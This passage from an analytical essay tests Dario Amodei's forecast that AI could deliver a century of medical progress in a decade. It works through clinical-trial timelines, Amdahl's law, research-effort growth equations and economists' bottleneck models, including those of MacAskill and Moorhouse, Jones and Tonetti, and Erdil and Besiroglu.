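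That would mean approval in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the project began. This is close to the fast end of the normal range, so the time AI saved at the start has shortened the total only modestly. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that the company takes 9 to 18 months to produce a candidate, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

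The Phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each. If enrolment takes the industry average of 16 months and the regulator's review takes about the same, the drug will need 44 months, only 12 of them for treatment. That total is in line with the investigator's estimate. At average pass rates, a drug that enters Phase 3 has about an even chance of approval.

### Do drugs found with AI fail less often?

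AI-assisted drugs seem to do better in Phase 1. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared small companies' drugs developed with verified help from AI with similar companies' drugs developed without it. In the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI-assisted drugs passed Phase 1, substantially more than the others. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI-assisted drugs have finished Phase 3 to judge how they do there.

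If AI raised the Phase 1 pass rate from 47 to 75 percent and left the other stages at their averages, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 percent. Companies would need to test nine or ten drugs for each approval instead of 15. This would be a considerable saving, but each successful drug would still take just as long.

The Phase 1 result also has a less flattering explanation. Chancellor reports that more than 75 percent of all drugs passed Phase 1 from 2006 to 2008 and fewer than 40 percent do now, partly because companies have begun to look for signs of benefit in Phase 1 and drop weak drugs early. A small company with one promising drug may be less willing to drop it. Roland replies that weak drugs would then fail in Phase 2, which has not happened, though the number of drugs is small.

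Most of the AI-assisted drugs in the comparison act on targets that biologists already knew. AI helped design the molecules, which may explain why they were safer. Companies usually find out in Phase 2 whether they chose the right target, and AI has had less chance to help with that choice.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Amodei's main hope is that AI will produce drugs that work much better. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a very large study to tell a small benefit from chance. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs about

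n = 16/d²

patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients (the standard deviation). A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group. A drug that is four times as effective needs 25.

A trial with 50 patients can recruit them much faster than one with 800, and regulators have quicker routes for drugs that look very promising. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval finish development about three years sooner, and those that US regulators label "breakthroughs" about 1.3 years sooner. The labels may not explain all of the time saved, because regulators give them to drugs that were already doing well.

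But small trials can miss rare harms. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people. Regulators may accept not knowing about rare harms when a drug treats a deadly cancer, but they probably should not when millions of healthy people would take a pill for decades.

Doctors can also shorten a trial by measuring a surrogate marker, something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. Rentosertib's trials measure lung capacity, for example, because waiting to see who dies would take much longer. Surrogates can save years, but they can also mislead. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable assumption that this would prevent deaths. A placebo-controlled trial then showed that patients on two of the drugs were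 more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo. AI may find better surrogates by searching medical records, but researchers still have to check that changing the surrogate changes the outcome.

Better laboratory models could reduce the number of failed trials. About 75 percent of the cost of developing drugs is spent on candidates that looked promising before human trials and then failed, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Researchers can grow organoids, small pieces of tissue that behave somewhat like an organ, and some hope to simulate whole cells or patients on a computer.

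A reliable simulated cell would be even more valuable, because it could replace days of waiting with minutes of computing. McCarty thinks it is a long way off. Biologists cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, one of the simplest and best-studied organisms, and they do not know what hundreds of its genes do. Building a simulation good enough to replace experiments will take many real experiments, so simulated cells are more likely to shorten the later part of Amodei's decade than the beginning.

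Automated laboratories already exist. Blekhman describes a San Francisco company, Capable, which announced in 2026 that it could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. To reach that speed, the company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Robots could also do more with faster-growing organisms. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes at best, but McCarty mentions a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, and says that faster growth could take a day or two off many experiments.

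Robots are less good at detecting when something has gone wrong. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose lab spent six months on a failing project before finding that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A person might have spotted an oily film on the dish, but a robot would have to be set up to check for one. AI with good vision may solve this, and it seems more like an engineering problem than a limit of biology.

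AI can also help researchers choose what to test. In one project to develop a vaccine against many coronaviruses, researchers used a machine-learning model to compare 15 million viral sequences and identify 10 of the virus's 29 proteins that stay the same across all of them. CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development* quotes one of the researchers as saying that this definitely sped up the work, though it helped only with the first step. Insilico has repeatedly taken 9 to 18 months per candidate, which is better evidence of a speedup.

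The largest time savings may come from reforming trials. Companies could plan the next phase before the last one ends, regulators could review data as they arrive, and hospitals could agree on standard contracts. None of this requires a scientific discovery, and the COVID vaccines showed that much of it is possible. AI could take over a lot of the paperwork and search medical records for suitable patients. Applied Clinical Trials suggests that AI could also reduce the idle time between trials.

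So far the industry's figures show no such gain. Development took longer in 2025 than in 2024, and Roland finds that AI has improved success rates at some small companies but has not sped up development overall. Amodei said in November 2026 that "all we have are early results" and that "experiments and clinical trials will still take time", according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026). He still expects AI to speed them up substantially.

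### Why ageing is the hardest case

Amodei's boldest medical prediction, a human lifespan of 150 years, would also take the longest to confirm. Someone who started a treatment at 70 in 2027 would not turn 150 until 2107.

A trial could still show within ten years that a drug had an important effect. From middle age on, a person's risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years. Suppose a drug made people age at half the normal speed from the age of 70. At 80 they would have the death rate of normal 75-year-olds, which is about a third lower than that of normal 80-year-olds. A trial with several thousand people could easily detect that difference. But doctors would still not know whether the benefit would last another 70 years, or whether some new illness would appear at 110, an age almost nobody has reached.

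The obvious shortcut is a surrogate marker for ageing. Researchers have built "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as the proteins in their blood. Amodei thinks the most important thing missing from the field may be a reliable marker, one that drugs cannot improve without slowing ageing. Rentosertib has shifted some of these clocks, but the doctor John Griffin writes in *The Arising* (2026) that patients' breathing and the drug's safety remain the decisive tests of whether it helps them.

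To confirm that an aging clock works, researchers would have to show that when a treatment slows people's clocks, those people also live longer, which takes decades. Tests in mice are faster because mice live for two or three years, but only three or four full lifespans fit into ten years. Amodei mentions drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. Nobody knows whether they would do the same for people, and the only sure way to find out is to wait and see how long treated people live.

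### Does AI speed up the wrong step?

Blekhman objects that AI speeds up work that was never the main cause of delay. AI can search the literature, suggest hypotheses and analyse data, but biologists spend most of their time waiting for other things. A grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months from application. Ethics committees, data agreements and visas can each take months, and peer review can take years.

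He uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction f of a project s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If reading and thinking take up 5 percent of a project and AI makes them 100 times faster, the project finishes only about 5 percent sooner. To make a project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 90 percent of it.

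This describes most AI tools in biology today well, though the 5 percent is Blekhman's illustration and not a measurement. It is less convincing against the AI that Amodei describes, which would also write the grant applications, direct the robots and choose experiments that need fewer repeats. Amdahl's law also concerns the time a single project takes, so Blekhman's argument counts more against quick first results than against running many projects at once. Amodei doubts quick first results too. Blekhman expects AI to transform science eventually, once institutions fix the delays around it.

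Some critics of Amodei's essay say instead that he underestimates how much AI could speed up research. They say he treats AI as a fixed number of geniuses, when it would keep getting smarter and more numerous, and could put more thought into getting round each delay than humanity has ever put into anything. They expect robots with human-like abilities to speed up experiments at least tenfold. Some also expect nanotechnology, in the form of tiny machines that could build and repair things molecule by molecule, to remove many of the remaining delays.

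A tenfold speedup is plausible for experiments that consist mainly of handling samples and waiting for staff. A robot can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a person who works 40, and it could also move faster. But Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup. If cell growth takes half of an experiment's time, even infinitely fast robots can only double the experiment's speed. Robots would speed up a clinical trial even less if patients had to take the drug for a year.

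Nanotechnology could change more, if it is possible. With machines that measured every cell in a patient's body, doctors might learn in days what they now infer from months of symptoms. But engineers would first have to invent such machines, using experiments that run at today's speeds. Amodei expects AI to go on improving itself, but thinks this will affect science less than people imagine because the other limits remain. The critics reply that nobody can be confident that a limit is unavoidable. They may be right about the later years, but they have not shown how the first round of experiments could avoid the delay.

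### How many tries fit into ten years

The table shows how many complete attempts at a drug, from choosing a target to approval, could be made one after another in a given period. The figure for today assumes three years before human trials and ten years in them. The other rows are illustrations.

The reformed case allows 12 months to find a candidate, 9 for animal tests and manufacturing, 6 for Phase 1, 12 for Phase 2, 18 for Phase 3 and 3 for approval, with no gaps between stages. Amodei suggests about a year per drug for the best case, roughly what the COVID vaccines took. That is impossible if patients need a year of treatment before doctors can see whether a drug works, so the table allows two and a half years for such diseases.

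| Conditions | Time per attempt | Attempts in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years | Time for three attempts in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 13 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 years |
| Reformed | 5 years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 15 years |
| Best case, slow disease | 2.5 years | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7.5 years |
| Best case, fast disease | 1 year | 1 | 5 | 10 | 3 years |

At present speeds, researchers would not finish even one of Amodei's "few tries" within his ten years, and the only new drugs to reach patients would be those already in development when powerful AI arrived. Under the reformed times, they could finish two, which is enough only if one of them succeeds. Three tries in a row would require something close to the best case, and for most chronic diseases would still take most of the decade.

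If the first new treatments arrive after seven and a half years, only two and a half years remain, and medicine has to advance at 40 times its normal speed to make a century of progress in ten years.

Discoveries that don't need testing on patients can come much sooner. A new microscope or a better way to edit genes counts as progress in biology as soon as it works in the laboratory, and Amodei's tenfold figure mostly concerns such discoveries. After ten years, biology could therefore be decades ahead of where it would otherwise have been, with most of the resulting drugs not yet available to patients.

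## How much progress would a flood of AI researchers buy?

If experiments were free and instant, a lack of researchers would be the only limit on research, and Amodei's tenfold estimate would depend entirely on what extra talent could achieve. He thinks it could achieve a great deal because he believes a shortage of talent is holding up major discoveries. Economists' standard equation for how research effort turns into progress allows a rough check on his figures.

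### Was talent what was missing?

Amodei noticed that the same few people keep making major discoveries, and luck alone is a poor explanation for this. If 100,000 biologists had equal chances and made 50 major discoveries, the chance that anyone made more than one would be about 1 percent. But someone who has made one discovery gets more money, better students and earlier access to new instruments. Those advantages would make a second discovery more likely even for a scientist no cleverer than the rest, and an AI would not gain them just by being clever.

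The same doubt applies to the evidence in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. The most obvious evidence is citations, and famous scientists attract citations partly because they are famous. The paper's chess example is cleaner evidence. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat a "world" team in which tens of thousands of people voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. At least in chess, a crowd of weaker players could not match one much better player. If biology is similar, a million copies of a brilliant AI scientist would add a lot, but the same number of mediocre ones might add little.

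The 25-year wait for CRISPR, Amodei's main example of a late discovery, looks less wasteful when you follow the steps. In 1987 researchers in Japan noticed odd repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA, but did not know what they were for. In 2005 several groups saw that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, which suggested that bacteria use them to recognise infections. An experiment on bacteria used to make yogurt confirmed this in 2007. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that they could aim one of the system's cutting enzymes at a DNA sequence of their choice.

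Most of the 25 years passed before anyone knew that CRISPR was an immune system. Once scientists knew, they took about five years to turn it into a programmable tool. For much of the earlier period, they had sequenced too few viruses and bacteria for anyone to find the matches, so more talent would probably have saved several years, but not all 25. However, researchers found the matches by searching databases, and an AI could do that for every published genome at once.

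Amodei also says that the scientific community often delays discoveries by failing to support promising work, as it did with mRNA vaccines. In that case, the inventor had the talent and the idea, but funders lacked the judgement to support the work. To solve this problem, an AI would have to persuade the funders or replace them.

Survivorship bias is a serious problem for Amodei's point about scrappy projects, because people remember the cheap ones that worked and forget the rest. If 10,000 small projects each had a 0.2 percent chance of a breakthrough and 100 large ones each had a 10 percent chance, the small projects would produce 20 breakthroughs on average and the large ones 10, even though each large project was 50 times as likely to succeed. Amodei does not count the failures, so his point doesn't show whether money matters.

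Survivorship bias can also work in Amodei's favour. The known examples of overdue discoveries are all connections that scientists eventually made, so there could be many more that they are still missing. His guess of "hundreds" is hard to test, but it is most believable for discoveries that combine facts already in print.

### Would the extra researchers ask new questions?

Thomas Wolf's *The Einstein AI model* (2025) uses CRISPR to argue the opposite. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, agrees with Amodei that one or two breakthroughs a year account for most scientific progress. But he thinks they come from people who question what everyone else believes, and that AI companies are training "very obedient students". He was a straight-A student himself, and was shocked to discover during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher who could rarely invent anything that wasn't already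 in a book. If current trends continue, he expects "a country of yes-men on servers" and no compressed century.

His evidence was that developers measure progress with exams whose answers people already know, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He expected AI to produce an exceptionally elegant proof soon, but said this would not be the kind of breakthrough he meant. In June 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that mastering the game of Go is impressive, but inventing such a game is the bigger challenge.

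In mathematics, Wolf would want an AI to open up a fruitful new area of research by connecting fields that had seemed unrelated. Much valuable science would not meet so high a standard. Biologists had been cutting DNA at chosen places with clumsier tools for years before 2012, so CRISPR was a far better answer to a question they were already asking. If Amodei's hundreds of discoveries are mostly like that, AI could make them without meeting Wolf's standard.

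A harder problem is how an AI would recognise a good new idea. A computer can check a proof, but experiments do not always settle which of two theories is better, as Alvin Djajadikerta notes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. Hendrik Lorentz explained the measurements of light by assuming that objects shrink as they move through an invisible "ether", while Einstein explained them without an ether. At first both theories fitted the data about equally well, and Einstein's proved its worth only later, through what it led to. An AI that judges ideas by how well they agree with existing science might have preferred Lorentz's theory.

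Djajadikerta also gives the example of William Farr, a physician who mapped deaths from cholera in London in 1849. Farr found that people on low ground died more often. He blamed bad air, but the reason was that they lived closer to the polluted Thames. An AI trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak but could not have discovered the germ, because nobody had recorded anything about germs. This is a good argument against relying on old data, but it has less force against Amodei's virtual biologist, which could ask someone to put the water under a microscope.

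### From researchers to progress

Even if AI researchers were as good as human ones, doubling their number might not double the pace of discovery. Economists usually write the relationship as

(growth rate of A) = α × L^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of knowledge or technology, L is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the speed. If it is 3/4, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, 100 times the effort produces only about 32 times the speed, and going ten times faster takes about 21.5 times the effort.

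Nobody knows what λ would be for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could be close to 1. They cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent waste in human science arises because the most able people become researchers first, so each new recruit is a little less able on average. Copies of an AI would all be equally able, but they might also all have the same ideas, which would make duplication worse. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers which found that scientists who use AI publish more, but that their combined work covers a range of topics about 5 percent narrower. These scientists used AI as a tool, so the result may not apply to AI working alone, but it shows how a shared tool can lead many researchers to the same data-rich problems.

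The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 2017 working-paper version estimated that research effort in the United States had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year. Productivity in the whole economy grew somewhat more slowly despite this, so growth per unit of research effort fell 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

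They found similar declines in medicine. For each published clinical trial on cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. The figure had risen in the decade before that, so new ideas can get easier to find for a while. (A count of published trials is also a crude measure of effort.)

The OECD describes a dispute over whether these measures show that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by the percentage improvement they produce. Suppose a fixed team of plant breeders raises a cornfield's yield by ten bushels every decade. Going from 100 to 110 bushels is a 10 percent gain, but going from 200 to 210 is only 5 percent, so the team appears half as productive even though it adds as much corn as before.

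This dispute makes little difference to a forecast measured in years of progress. Human scientists working without AI would also find new ideas harder to reach, so β affects them and AI alike. The forecast depends more on how fast research effort would have grown without AI. If effort has to grow 4 percent a year to keep progress steady, each year of progress takes about 4 percent more effort than the one before.

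### MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. The 25-fold figure is the product of two yearly increases. The computing hardware available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold, and the number of equally capable AIs that the same hardware can run grows about tenfold. As evidence for the tenfold figure, they note that the price of using a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (fragments of words) in less than three years.

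Even 25-fold growth has little effect on science while AI does only a tiny share of the research, so the calculation starts at "parity", when AI contributes as much as all human researchers together. Amodei's country of geniuses would start at about parity or beyond it. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, roughly the number of researchers in the world.

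MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how far effort could grow in the following decade.

| | Cautious case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | No growth | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold (5-fold a year) | 100 trillion-fold (25-fold a year) |

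The cautious case assumes that power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. The fast case assumes that AI does speed up its own improvement. Progress is limited in both cases. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse think training runs can grow only about 10,000-fold from their 2025 size before they reach limits such as electricity supply.

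With λ at 3/4, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow 600- to 1,000-fold. If effort grows at a steady rate throughout the decade, the equation gives about 2,600-fold. In the cautious case, research effort grows thousands of times more than either figure requires, and they conclude that this would produce more than 300 years of progress.

The weakest part of this argument is probably the conversion of computing power into researchers. The 25-fold estimate assumes that 25 times as many copies do 25 times as much useful research, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call reasonable but open to disagreement. They also assume that research keeps a roughly constant share of the computing power, though the online version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says this share need not be a majority. In one respect the estimate is conservative,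 because it assumes that every improvement goes into running more copies, when developers could also use it to make each copy smarter.

Measuring an AI's output by how long humans would need to match it can also exaggerate progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to produce what one year of AlphaFold did, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biology as a whole did not advance by 80 years, because AlphaFold excelled at one task and biologists still had to do all the others.

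### Year by year

A total for the decade hides when the progress arrives, but the equation can show that too. Let λ be 1, so that no work is wasted, and let human effort without AI grow 4 percent a year. Adding up the equation over time then gives

Y = ln(1 + nE) / n

where Y is the number of years of progress, n is ln 1.04 (about 0.039), and E is the total effort so far, measured in years of work by everyone doing research at the start.

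If effort starts at 1 and grows 25-fold over the first year, it averages about 7.5 during that year, so E is 7.5 and Y is 6.5. Progress is slightly less than effort because later ideas take more effort to find. The table repeats the calculation for later years and for the cautious case, counting only AI researchers. Adding human researchers would raise the first figure from 6.5 to 7.3 and make even less difference later.

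| Calendar year after parity | Years of progress if effort grows 25-fold a year | Years of progress if effort grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Second | 48 | 9 |
| Third | 79 | 24 |
| Fourth | 82 | 36 |
| Fifth | 82 | 40 |
| Total after ten years | about 710 | about 320 |

Even with free and instant experiments, science would not jump from its normal speed to 100 times that speed. At 25-fold growth, the first century of progress would take about two years and seven months. In the cautious case it would take a little under five years. Duplicated work would slow the start further. With λ at 3/4, the first three figures in the 25-fold column fall to 4, 27 and 67, although the speed in later years ends up the same. (The ten-year total in the cautious case falls to about 285, slightly below MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure.)

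The speed levels off because each year of progress takes 4 percent more effort than the last. 1.04 to the 82nd power is about 25, so effort that grows 25-fold a year can sustain at most 82 years of progress a year. To sustain a century of progress every year, effort would have to grow about 50-fold a year.

The slow start depends on AI research effort beginning equal to human effort. If AI researchers arrived all at once with 25 times the effort of human researchers, perhaps because a company had made a much better model, the first year would produce about 54 years of progress. With 100 times the effort, it would produce 87. Amodei's description allows for a start like this, since several million copies at 100 times human speed would do the work of several hundred million people. So the equation only moderately supports his doubts about a century of progress in the first year, and his case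 still depends mainly on the time that experiments take.

### The price of a thousand years

Amodei is more open to 1,000 years of progress in ten, but the equation gives that much less support. If effort grows 4 percent a year, the last year of a century needs about 50 times today's effort, and the last year of a millennium needs about 10^17 times. To fit the whole millennium into ten calendar years at a steady growth rate, effort would have to grow about 81-fold a year, or 10^19-fold in total.

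That is 100,000 times more than in MacAskill and Moorhouse's fast case. If computing power for training and for running AI each grew 10,000-fold, the most they expect in a decade, algorithms would have to become about 10^11 times more efficient to make up the rest. Their most optimistic figure for a decade is 10^9. By one measure, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does, which is why they think algorithms can still improve a lot. But 10^11 is a million times larger than that gap, so a thousand years of progress in ten may be physically impossible on this baseline.

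However, the baseline becomes strange over such a long period, because it assumes that without AI the number of human researchers would have kept growing at 4 percent a year. Ten million researchers would become about 500 million after a century, which is just about imaginable, and roughly 10^24 after a thousand years, which is more than a hundred trillion for every person now alive.

Suppose instead that the human research workforce had stayed at its present size. Progress would have slowed as ideas got harder to find, and a thousand years of it would amount to only about 94 years at the old pace. AI effort growing 25-fold a year would match that in two and a half years, and even the cautious case would match it in under five. But "100 years in 1 year" would also become easy, because in the second calendar year alone AI would do as much work as the fixed workforce would do in 186 years.

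Amodei does not say how many biologists he imagines working in the year 2900. Depending on that number, his thousand-year figure requires either an almost impossible amount of thinking or a fairly modest amount. A forecast of a single century of progress depends much less on this assumption, so it is the better one to debate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favourable equation, which they credit to Phil Trammell. With λ fixed, every doubling of effort speeds up research by the same percentage. But a growing population of AI researchers would probably take on the most easily divided work first, until newcomers had almost nothing to do except wait for results. To represent this, they make the speed of progress depend on the logarithm of effort and, for simplicity, ignore the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times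 faster. They concede that once ideas also get harder to find, it is no longer clear that AI would deliver a century of progress in a decade.

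## What if thinking is not the scarce input?

When many AI researchers are waiting for results, experiments are the scarce input, so adding more researchers helps very little. How much they help depends on how much of the research process AI cannot speed up and how well extra thinking can replace that part.

Amdahl's law, which Blekhman applied to a single project, also limits research as a whole. If AI cannot speed up a tenth of the work, research can never go more than 10 times faster. For research to go 100 times faster, that part has to be 1 percent of the work or less.

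Speeding up the work also gets harder close to the limit. If 5 percent of the work stays at its old speed, AI has to make the rest 19 times faster to make the whole ten times faster. If 9 percent stays at its old speed, AI has to make the rest 91 times faster.

### Trading thinking for experiments

Amdahl's law treats research as a fixed list of steps, but scientists can often substitute one kind of work for another. A chemist with plenty of computing time and few test tubes can simulate a thousand molecules and make only the ten most promising. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easy such substitutions are. If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to experiments, laboratories that spend their money well will use about σ percent more thinking per experiment.

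The usual formula is

Y = [a × T^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the amount of research, T the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimenting, all set to 1 at the start, and a is the share of spending that goes to thinking. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so T^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. If experiments stay at 1, research can then never exceed

(1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

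The table assumes that laboratories start by spending equal amounts on thinking and experiments.

| σ | Most that unlimited thinking can achieve | Thinking needed for 10 times the research | Thinking needed for 100 times the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 2 times | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 4,100-fold | Impossible |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 220-fold | 2 million-fold |
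| 1 | No limit | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

At σ = 0.5, ten times as much thinking produces 1.8 times as much research, and even an infinite amount produces only twice as much. At σ = 0.8, that limit rises to 16 times as much. A forecast can therefore depend more on σ than on how intelligent the AI is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for the need for experiments by requiring research effort to grow 10,000-fold over a decade instead of 1,000-fold. Whether that is enough depends on σ. If σ is 1 and the shares are equal, the requirement is the square of the original 1,000, or millionfold growth, which their cautious case of ten-million-fold growth still meets. If σ is 0.5, research can't speed up tenfold unless laboratories do more experiments, no matter how much thinking is added.

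### Spending the savings on experiments

If thinking becomes cheap, laboratories could spend the savings on more experiments. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes up Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence by modeling a laboratory that has a fixed budget and moves its savings to the work that is still expensive. This raises the exponent in the ceiling from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). With equal shares and σ = 0.5, research can then grow up to fourfold instead of twofold.

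Jones reports that about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to labour, and the rest to equipment, materials and buildings. If AI did all the labour for free and everything else kept its present price, Jones's formula with σ = 0.5 gives a maximum speed-up of 9 times, close to Amodei's tenfold figure. But this labour includes technicians who feed mice and handle samples, so AI would need capable robots to do all of it. If AI could replace only half the labour, the maximum would be 2.25 times.

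Jones calculates that AI would have to take over about half of what human researchers do to make research ten times faster. If it took over only a quarter, research could go at most 4 times faster, and if it took over 90 percent, up to 225 times faster. These limits are generous, because they assume that the machines already in use, from computers to microscopes, become infinitely productive too.

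The value of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated σ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below 1 in all of them, with a median of about 0.5. At that value, the formula without moving money is Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. However, the study looked at how a team's results vary with its members, so it measured how well one colleague can make up for another. That may differ a lot from how well thinking can make up for a missing experiment.

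A single σ also hides large differences between fields. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing a drug or a chip requires physical processes, whereas AI can write and test software thousands of times on a computer. Almost nothing would slow AI down in pure mathematics.

People disagree about how to combine progress across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could produce a century's worth even if medicine did not advance. Jones thinks bottlenecks apply again when the economy combines the results, because people need many different things at once. For example, someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease. An average is reasonable for counting discoveries, but Amodei's forecast is about medicine, so a century of progress in mathematics would not fulfil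 it.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Most work on this problem concerns the economy rather than the laboratory. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the basic model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treats AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarises the model: AI that automates research could make growth rise without limit under some conditions. But growth can also stay modest even when automation is nearly complete, because of Baumol effects. A string quartet needs as many players today as it did in Beethoven's time, and as everything else gets cheaper, work like this takes up a growing share of spending and slows overall growth.

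Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify the idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, people or machines can do each task, machines improve faster than people, and firms switch to machines when they become cheaper. The same process automates research. Every task is essential, so the economy is only as productive as its "weak links" allow. They estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost, even if existing machines had kept improving. The estimate is shaky because they had ChatGPT judge which tasks firms had automated in each period.

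They set σ at 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily machines replace workers, which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They also point out that the share of American business income spent on computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3 percent, even though computing power has become far cheaper and firms have far more of it. If σ were above 1, the drop in price would have raised that share.

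With σ at 0.3, output would rise by only 18 percent in total if infinitely productive AI took over all the work that people do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti assume is a third of the economy. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI might bring that much growth every year. With σ at 0.75, the same change would more than triple output.

The gain is larger when automation keeps spreading to new tasks. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, Jones and Tonetti's model has growth reaching only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is a sign that the equations have stopped describing anything real.)

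Erdil and Besiroglu get a much larger result from the same kind of formula. If AI makes 90 percent of tasks almost free and σ is 0.5, they calculate that output rises 100-fold, while Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 10-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is higher because they assume that everyone who used to do the automated tasks moves to the remaining ones, so ten times as many people work on each. Jones and Tonetti's assumption that people don't move is more realistic over a few months, because a theoretical physicist can't immediately run a mouse facility. Over ten years, many scientists could learn to run experiments that AI has designed.

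The 100-fold rise is one of three arguments that Erdil and Besiroglu give for explosive growth, which they define as more than 30 percent a year. The others are that a growing AI workforce would produce more ideas, and that companies could build AI workers much faster than people can raise children. They consider nine objections, including regulation and shortages of energy and land, but find none decisive. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

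Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built a simulation called GATE. *GATE* (2025) combines a model of how computing power leads to better AI, a model of which tasks that AI can automate, and a growth model in which people decide how much to invest. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The default σ is about 0.6. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the default settings led to growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely, so GATE is poor evidence about dates. Growth usually still accelerated enormously when Epoch AI made the bottlenecks much stricter. The simulation does usefully illustrate that a ceiling can rise when people invest the gains.

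The dispute continues. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads fast enough. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) identifies a risk for research on AI itself, that growth will slow if the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks too slowly.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last bottleneck will be checking AI's work, and that even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent left to human overseers would prevent a singularity (growth without limit). The paper may be right, but Amodei's forecast requires much less than that. Under Amdahl's law, a 1 percent bottleneck still allows a 100-fold speed-up. If σ = 0.3 and people and money are not reallocated, it allows a speed-up of about 7-fold.

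In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The AI that Amodei has in mind would make those choices too.
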